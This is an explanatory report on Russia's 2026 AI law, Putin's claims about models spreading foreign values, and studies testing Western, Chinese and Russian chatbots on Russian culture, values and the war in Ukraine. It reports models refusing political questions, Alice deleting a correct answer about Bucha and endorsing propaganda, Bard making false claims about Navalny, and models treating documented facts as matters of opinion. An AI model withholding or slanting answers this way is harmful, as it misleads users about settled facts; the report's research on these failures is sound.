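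Developers of approved sovereign and national models can train them on freely accessible copyrighted works without infringing copyright, and they get easier access to state data. The government can also reserve sensitive areas, such as its own information systems, for approved models, which may give their developers guaranteed customers.

Natalya Kasperskaya, president of the software company InfoWatch, said the law would cement the monopoly of Sberbank and Yandex and lead to the collapse of the Russian AI industry, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026). She also complained that it gave people almost no protection, such as a right to refuse the use of AI. The March draft had included a limited form of that right. Firm.One warned that state support, combined with the high cost of entering the market, could bring approved developers into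 conflict with competition law.

### The speech of 26 November 2026

Putin spoke about values again at AI Journey on 26 November 2026, where Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, joined him. Putin said that a model trained on foreign values "imperceptibly" suggests them to millions of people and forms "their consciousness and value code" (RIA Novosti, *Путин: модель ИИ незаметно формирует ценностный код у миллионов людей*, 2026). In his view, this concerns the sovereignty of "our thinking" as well as technological independence.

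Much as in 2023, Putin asked public authorities and scientific, artistic and cultural institutions to digitise more material for training Russian models. But his aim had become more ambitious. According to Kommersant's *Путин призвал обучать ИИ-модели на отечественных ценностях* (2026), he said Russia had to keep up with AI both to preserve its identity and to prove "the advantage of our values". In 2023 he had spoken of the diversity of the world and the wisdom of all civilisations. BRICS partners may find it harder to support a claim that Russian values are better.

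Putin also warned that Russia must avoid a situation where outsiders "press a button, and everything stops working". He thought it no less dangerous if they covertly used a program for their own purposes. His example, in Kommersant's *Путин: нельзя допустить использования ИИ против России* (2026), was the foreign partners who "simply left" and put Russian enterprises in difficulty. He told the audience they understood why the partners had left, but did not mention the war in Ukraine. This fear is better supported than the claim about values, since foreign suppliers did leave.

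Putin proposed that every mobile operating system include a "choice window" where people could select an AI model, including a Russian one. He also said that Russia should avoid excessive bans and that blocking technology was impossible, according to Prime's *Путин на AI Journey* (2026). A choice window could help Russian companies compete with preinstalled assistants. It would do little about imperceptible influence, because people cannot take a model's values into account if they do not notice them.

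Putin asked the government to prepare further measures, including legal ones, to speed up the use of Russian models, and proposed updating the national AI strategy to run to 2036, according to Anadolu Agency's *Putin, yabancı yapay zeka teknolojilerine bağımlılık konusunda uyardı*. Such requests do not always take effect; the 2023 plan to make companies adopt AI in return for federal subsidies, for example, never became law, bne IntelliNews reported.

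### From omission to persuasion

In 2023 Putin's main complaint was that Western models left Russia out. Researchers can check this by questioning the models. The 2026 claim would apply even to a model that covered Russian literature well and described Russian history accurately, because it could still draw users towards foreign views through the considerations it put first or the customs it treated as normal.

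Testing this requires evidence about people as well as models. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to different models for several months and measure their views before and after. Asking users whether a chatbot had influenced them would not be enough, since Putin says they do not notice the influence. He cited no experiment and named no foreign model in the passages that RIA Novosti and Kommersant quoted.

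The argument changed gradually. In December 2024 Putin already based his case for worldview sovereignty on the values of a model's developers, and in November 2025 he added models' influence on whole countries. By 2026 a model could count as a threat even if it did not ignore or cancel Russian culture.

If training AI models on foreign values can shape the minds of millions without their knowledge, so can training them on an official Russian list of values. Putin seems to accept this, because he wants Russian models to reflect Russian values. He objects to foreign control of this influence, and has proposed nothing to help users detect it.

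### Sber's offer abroad

According to KKMP, the March draft also aimed to promote Russian AI in foreign markets, help partner countries close the "digital divide", and create a "single space" of trusted technology led by Russia.

Sber is the most prominent seller. At the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, it presented a package ranging from language models to "physical agents" such as robots. Alexander Vedyakhin, first deputy chairman of Sberbank's management board, called the package "a declaration of technological sovereignty", a-ai.ru reported. Its main language model, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, was 40% smaller than the previous version and generated long texts four times faster. A smaller, faster model could appeal to countries of the Global South with few advanced chips. But unless those countries could run it without Sber, Moscow would be able to cut off their access,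 the same power Putin fears other countries having over Russia.

### Doctrine, culture or business

Anna Varfolomeeva, an analyst of Russian information operations, gave a military explanation for the proposed restrictions in Small Wars Journal in May 2026, seven weeks before the Duma passed the law without the cross-border clause. She traced the restrictions to the Moscow protests of December 2011, which in her account led Putin to conclude that Western values had become a means of destabilising his government. Russia's 2014 military doctrine then listed information activity that undermines "historical, spiritual and patriotic traditions", especially among the young, as a military threat.

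Varfolomeeva also cites 2023 articles in *Military Thought*, the defence ministry's journal. In them, serving and retired officers argue that common values let a society mobilise in a crisis, and they treat the "mental sphere" where values form as a battlefield. By this reasoning, a foreign chatbot that millions of Russians consult every day is a security problem even if it never gets a fact wrong. Varfolomeeva argues that Russia uses the same technology against others. OpenAI found that a network connected to Rybar, a pro-Kremlin military blogging operation, had used ChatGPT to write material in Russian, English and Spanish for audiences in Africa and elsewhere.

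Her argument explains why values appear in a law about software, and why officials worried about young people's outlook long before ChatGPT existed. It also fits Putin's claim about imperceptible influence and his interest in linking AI to defence. It does less to explain what happened to the draft. A government that saw ChatGPT mainly as a weapon would probably not give up the power to ban it after businesses complained, or readily let companies build national models on Chinese ones, which could also carry foreign values.

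Varfolomeeva acknowledges that doctrine rarely leads directly to coordinated action, and leaves open whether anyone at the centre is directing the policy. This caution is sensible, but it makes her theory hard to refute, because the theory fits whether the state bans foreign models or leaves them alone. Her sources show what officers think, and are weaker evidence of what the digital ministry's drafters intended.

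Protecting culture, the official reason, best explains the calls to digitise archives and partly explains the values check. It does not require the rules on ownership and data centres, because a foreign-owned company could train a model on Russian literature just as well as a Russian-owned one. The conditions that Denuo and Pepeliaev Group describe also include no test of whether a model knows Russian literature or can write in Tatar.

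Protecting domestic firms explains much more of the July law, including the ownership rule, the reserved state market, the copyright exemption and the permission to use open foreign components. Osborn had already judged the March proposals likely to benefit Sberbank and Yandex. Commercial interests may also explain the retreat, since compulsory labels and wider liability would have burdened Russian companies too. But a government that cared only about Sberbank and Yandex would have kept the power to ban their strongest competitors and would not have subjected the two companies to a check on values.

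Fear of dependence explains the demand for Russian data centres, and why Dyakov would accept Qwen on a Russian server but not ChatGPT on an American one. The July law is mostly industrial policy. It also includes a condition about values, but the government has not yet shown how much that condition will matter.

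## What tests of Western and Russian models show

Researchers have given Western and Russian models exam questions, opinion surveys and questions about the war in Ukraine. The results partly support Putin's claim. The Western models tested do worse than the best Russian ones on questions about Russian culture, and their answers lean towards Western values. But Russian models refuse more questions about Russian politics, and one of the best known began as a Chinese model.

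### Omission, slant and refusal

The word "cancelling" covers several faults in an answer: leaving out something important (omission), presenting it in a way that favours one side (slant), and not answering (refusal). The table below illustrates them with invented answers to the questions "Who were the great poets of the twentieth century?" and "What happened in Bucha in 2022?" Bucha is a town near Kyiv where Russian troops killed civilians in March 2022. Moscow says the massacre was staged.

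| | Question about poets | Question about Bucha |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Names Eliot, Yeats and Neruda, but no Russian | Says Russian troops held the town and then withdrew, but does not mention the dead |
| Slant | Includes Anna Akhmatova, but only as a victim of Stalin, with nothing about her verse | Mentions the dead, but treats the claim of staging as equally well supported |
| Refusal | Declines to discuss Russian writers | Offers to change the subject |

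Omission is the hardest fault to notice, because the user has to know what is missing. It is also easy to allege unfairly, since any list of three poets leaves out nearly everyone. A researcher would have to ask many times and compare several models before concluding that one of them underrepresents Russians. A refusal is easy to notice, but its cause can be unclear, because a filter may have blocked the subject or the model may lack information about it.

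Most knowledge tests use direct questions about a subject. A model could answer every question about Akhmatova correctly and still never mention her unless asked.

### Knowledge of Russian culture

The Russian benchmark *SLAVA* (Chetvergov, Sharafetdinov and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on about 14,000 Russian-language questions in history, social studies, geography and political science, subjects that the state considers especially important. Most of the researchers work at the Presidential Academy, a state university, and they hoped the benchmark would contribute to worldview sovereignty. More than 88% of the questions came from public collections for Russia's school-leaving exam. One asks which of four novels dates from the 1920s and 1930s, and the answer is Bulgakov's *The Master and Margarita*. The researchers also rated how sensitive each question was. Even their example of a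 highly sensitive question, about which states have imposed the most sanctions on Russia, has a factual answer.

In the results for late 2024, the Chinese model Qwen2, from Alibaba, scored highest with 52.4 out of 100, ahead of the Russian models GigaChat Pro (48.4) and YandexGPT Pro (40.9). The best Western model, a small version of Google's Gemma 2, scored 34.9, and random answers scored 11.6. Chetvergov and colleagues acknowledge that a foreign model did best on questions tied to Russian identity.

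That ranking depends on how the scores are averaged. The overall score gives equal weight to each question format, and some formats require an answer in exactly the right form. In the average by subject, GigaChat Pro led with 61.0 and the small Gemma was less than seven points behind. A larger version of Gemma scored 8.7 overall, worse than random guessing, probably more because its answers were badly formatted than because it lacked knowledge of Russian history. Filters in Sber's and Yandex's services may also have lowered the Russian models' scores by blocking up to 5% of the questions.

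Yandex published newer results in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), its technical report on a model released in November 2026. Yandex compared the new model with its own 2025 model, three Chinese models (DeepSeek, GLM and a small version of Qwen) and Nvidia's American model, Nemotron. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on five of the tests, all but the last in Russian.

| Test | Yandex 2026 | Yandex 2025 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3.5-35B | Nemotron 3 Super |
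|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 86.5 | 81.2 | 80.7 | 59.1 | 59.2 | 66.3 |
| School literature | 73.8 | 72.0 | 69.1 | 51.4 | 51.8 | 55.8 |
| School history | 82.0 | 76.7 | 76.9 | 62.8 | 65.9 | 70.2 |
| Difficult general facts | 67.9 | 65.9 | 65.4 | 48.6 | 47.2 | 54.5 |
| English-language trivia | 79.0 | 84.0 | 89.4 | 83.5 | 71.4 | 89.8 |

Nemotron was 20 points behind the new Yandex model on culture and 18 behind on literature. This supports the modest version of Putin's complaint, that Western models are weaker on Russian subjects. But Nemotron still answered two-thirds of the culture questions correctly, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that Russia does not exist for such models. The gap is also poor evidence of Western hostility, since GLM, a Chinese model of similar size, scored lower than Nemotron on all four Russian tests. Yandex's model trailed Nemotron by 11 points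 on English-language trivia.

Yandex had an advantage in its own comparison because it based many of the questions on what people ask its search engine and assistant, and used tests of this kind to guide the model's development. The questions on general facts also go well beyond Russian culture, and one involves putting capybaras and guinea pigs in order of size. A larger limitation is that neither SLAVA nor Yandex's comparison includes ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, the Western models that people are most likely to use. Many of these chatbots can also search the web, which makes simple factual questions much easier.

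The training text accounts for part of the gap. When Yandex trained two versions of the same design, the one trained on better-selected text scored 56.1% on the difficult general facts, and the other scored 51.2%. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), a report on a small model with a special focus on Russian, points to the heavy use of English, which makes up over 90% of the training text of most small models. Gamayun outscored the similarly sized version of Meta's Llama 3.2 on every test its developers considered, after training on less than a third as much text. One of those tests was *MERA* (2024), a Russian benchmark that includes quiz questions about Russian artists, poets and historical figures.

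Besides the scarcity of text, there is at least one documented case of deliberate exclusion. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a European model, describes how its developers filtered Russian-language text more strictly to remove state propaganda. It argues that Russian law suppresses other views on certain topics, so web pages from Russia mostly repeat the state's position. Putin could fairly cite this as a case of Western developers treating Russian sources selectively. But the filter's stated target is propaganda, and removing false claims about the war need not remove works by writers such as Chekhov. A crude filter might still remove some honest Russian writing on the same topics.

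### Western values and Russian culture

The best-known evidence of a Western lean comes from giving models questions from opinion surveys. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), Tao and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT models ten questions from surveys of people's values in 112 countries and territories. They asked each question in ten wordings, averaged the answers and placed each model on a two-dimensional map of cultures, where distance shows how far a model's values differ from a country's. All five GPT models were close to English-speaking and Protestant European countries, according to the summary in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026). OpenAI has since replaced those models, so the result is better evidence about models at the time of Putin's 2023 speech than about today's.

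In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. They didn't ask the models for opinions, because the answers change with the wording of the question. Each model then read its own description in a new conversation and rated how favourable it was on a five-point scale. The researchers had also labelled the figures by their causes and beliefs, which let them compare how favourably each model described people with different views.

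Western models were relatively favourable to people associated with equality, minority groups, human rights and peace. The three Russian models, which included GigaChat and YandexGPT, were relatively favourable to people associated with anti-imperialism and Marxism. These results support Putin's claim that models reflect the norms of the places where they are made. Averaged across the models, answers were also more critical of the West when the question was in Russian, so a Russian who uses a foreign chatbot in Russian may get a less Western answer than an English speaker would.

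The study provides little evidence about omission, because Buyl and colleagues chose only figures with Wikipedia articles in all six languages, which excludes almost anyone the English-speaking world has overlooked. Its scores are also relative, so a model can describe Soviet leaders less favourably than other models do without being hostile to them, let alone to Russian music.

A chatbot can favour Western values without erasing Russian culture. It might explain Dostoevsky's Orthodox faith accurately and quote him well, yet give advice about divorce that fits Swedish attitudes better than Russian ones. Another model's answers might match every item on the official list of traditional values, yet the model might be unable to identify Akhmatova. Russian culture also includes much that conflicts with the list. Tolstoy's later pacifism, for example, is hard to reconcile with the official idea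 of service to the Fatherland. Tuning a model to fit the list could therefore make its picture of Russian culture less complete.

A Western lean might still matter if it changes users' views, as Putin claimed in 2026. Samokhodskyi's *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* (2026) cites a study of nearly 77,000 people by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, which found that chatbots are very effective at changing political opinions. This makes Putin's fear more plausible, but a chatbot used to persuade people is different from one that gives everyday help with a slight Western lean.

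### What the models refuse to discuss

In May 2024 Valery Fadeyev, an official close to Putin who heads the presidential Human Rights Council, complained that Russia's two most common voice assistants, Yandex's Alice and its rival Marusya, would not answer "Who does Donbas belong to?" or "What happened in Bucha?" Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Head of Russia's Human Rights Council condemns Yandex voice assistants* reports that he had expected "hard propaganda" from ChatGPT, but found that it "gives the opinion of one side and then the other". The assistants also avoided questions about laws allowing the seizure of Russian assets, according to The Moscow Times (2024).

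Alexander Kraynov, Yandex's director of AI development, replied that mistakes on some subjects could lead to criminal prosecution. He said a wrong answer would probably get the assistant banned, so the best the company could do was avoid the question. Igor Ashmanov, another member of the council, objected to the very idea of balanced answers, because companies sell the assistants as companions for children and "a child should have only one answer". Fadeyev wanted Russian models to speak about the war, but Kraynov's reply shows why they did not. A company that fears prosecution has good reason to prefer a refusal, even when it has the right information.

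Larger tests found the same pattern. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) examined 156,486 answers from 14 models that were asked, in six languages, to describe political figures. GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often in Russian, and most often when the figure was born in Russia. Some of their refusals repeated the same prepared message, which suggests a filter added to the model. When asked about Hunter Biden, the former American president's son, YandexGPT sent the user to a search page.

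Western models also refused. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused more than the other Western models, and especially often about figures from the United States and other developed countries. Noels and colleagues also checked whether each model left out accusations or praise that at least 80% of the models mentioned. YandexGPT and the American model Claude were among those that left out the most. But both gave shorter answers than average, and the 80% standard may be unfair to Russian models because most of the panel was Western.

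Urman and Makhortykh found that Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, consistently refused to answer Russian-language questions about Putin, even when Google Search had the information. Its refusals broadly matched censorship guidelines that, according to leaks from Yandex, came from the Russian authorities. Bard was also more likely than the other chatbots to make false claims about the government's opponents, such as Alexei Navalny. Russian readers were therefore missing information about Russia, as Putin had complained, but the refusals helped the Kremlin because it also wanted to suppress much of that information. The tests covered Bard and GPT models up to GPT-4o, so they do not describe current products.

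### Answers about the war

More recent tests of chatbots on the war are smaller. In January 2026 Samokhodskyi published a test that asked six chatbots seven questions in English, Ukrainian and Russian. The Western models answered 86–95% correctly and never endorsed Russian propaganda outright. Alice endorsed it in six of its seven answers in Russian (86%) and refused six of the seven questions in English. With so few questions, one different answer would change either of Alice's figures by 14 points.

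Alice also refused a question it could answer. *Russia's war in Ukraine* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that when Alice was asked in English whether the Bucha massacre was staged, it gave a correct answer and then replaced it with a statement that it could not respond. More Russian training text would not solve this problem, because something removed the answer after the model had produced it.

By July 2026 Alice was answering more questions, at least in English. Russia Matters' *How Biased Are Chatbots on Ukraine War?* (2026) put nine questions to five chatbots from different countries. Alice at first declined to answer three, on who started the war and who was responsible for starting and continuing it, but when pressed it answered "Russia" to one of them. It also called the conflict a war and rejected the Kremlin's term "special military operation". The questions differed from Samokhodskyi's,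 so Alice may not have changed as much as the results suggest. Its answers to users in Moscow may also be less frank.

In an informal test by iva, a user of the online forum LessWrong, GigaChat refused three of 21 politically sensitive questions in Russian and showed a pro-Russian bias on three. Alibaba's Qwen, asked similar questions about China in Chinese, showed a pro-government bias on 19 of 21. The test used a downloadable version of GigaChat, which would not include any filters that Sber adds to its own service. Another AI model wrote the questions and judged the answers, so the numbers are only a rough guide.

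None of this suggests that Western chatbots hide the Russian government's position. *LLMs as information warriors?* (2024), an audit covering 2023 and 2024, found that Google's chatbot mentioned the Russian perspective in 45% of its answers to Russian-language questions about disputed claims, and that Perplexity, an AI search engine, did so in 50%. ISD, a research organisation that studies disinformation, found sources linked to the Kremlin in just over 10% of chatbots' answers to neutral questions and in almost a quarter of their answers to questions that invited a pro-Russian view.

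Samokhodskyi found that 5–19% of Western models' answers treated well-documented facts as matters of perspective, which he criticises as "bothsidesism". Fadeyev, however, seemed to prefer ChatGPT's presentation of both sides to silence. Samokhodskyi has the better case on a settled fact such as the killings in Bucha, because giving a false denial equal weight misleads the reader. His complaint that these answers are too generous to Moscow is the opposite of Putin's.

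### Russian models with foreign origins

Yandex's main model of October 2025 was an adaptation of Alibaba's Qwen. Yandex says in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* that it started from the published parameters of Qwen3-235B and trained them further on several trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), with an emphasis on Russian. Yandex trained its 2026 model from scratch in a project that took about six months, but used techniques that the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek had published. Sber says in *GigaChat Family* (2025) that it trained its models from scratch for Russian. Smaller Russian projects often adapt Western models. Saiga, for example, has versions based on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma.

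Under the July 2026 law, Yandex's 2025 model, which was based on Qwen, could have qualified only as a national model, because Russian developers must carry out every stage of a sovereign model's development. The distinction may matter less for culture than the law implies. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* argues that adapted models inevitably lack deep local knowledge, but the Qwen-based model scored 81.2% on Yandex's culture test, compared with 86.5% for the model trained from scratch. Some of that improvement probably came from better text and a newer design. A country can teach a foreign model most of what it wants a chatbot to know about its literature by training the model further on its own books.

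Tuning a model for a particular country does not guarantee that its answers will match that country's politics either. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) compared Google's Gemma with versions adapted for Russian and Ukrainian users. For each of ten disputed claims about Ukraine, such as Putin's that Russians and Ukrainians are "one people", the models had to divide 100% between two opposing positions. The Russian version, Saiga, rejected Russian disinformation most strongly, while a Ukrainian version resisted it least when questioned in Russian. Kamińska and Klynina attribute this more to the choice of training text, the languages covered and the form of the question than to a model's national origin. Forced choices can also exaggerate small differences.

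The case for sovereign models is stronger when it rests on diversity of outlook. Noels and colleagues recommend encouraging models with a wider range of regional and ideological outlooks, and suggest that antimonopoly rules and investment in home-grown AI could help. They also warn that overly strict regulation could harm freedom of expression and create ideological silos. A Russian model could add to that range, but it adds less if its makers fear prosecution for its answers.

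Putin could still argue that a Russian adaptation of a foreign model keeps the original's values. Yandex's 2025 model is a good test case because it started from a Qwen model, a later version of which gave the pro-Beijing answers in iva's check. Researchers could ask the Yandex model about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square and compare its answers with Qwen's. If it still gave pro-Beijing answers after several trillion tokens of further training, Putin's worry would be well founded, but the foreign influence would be Chinese.
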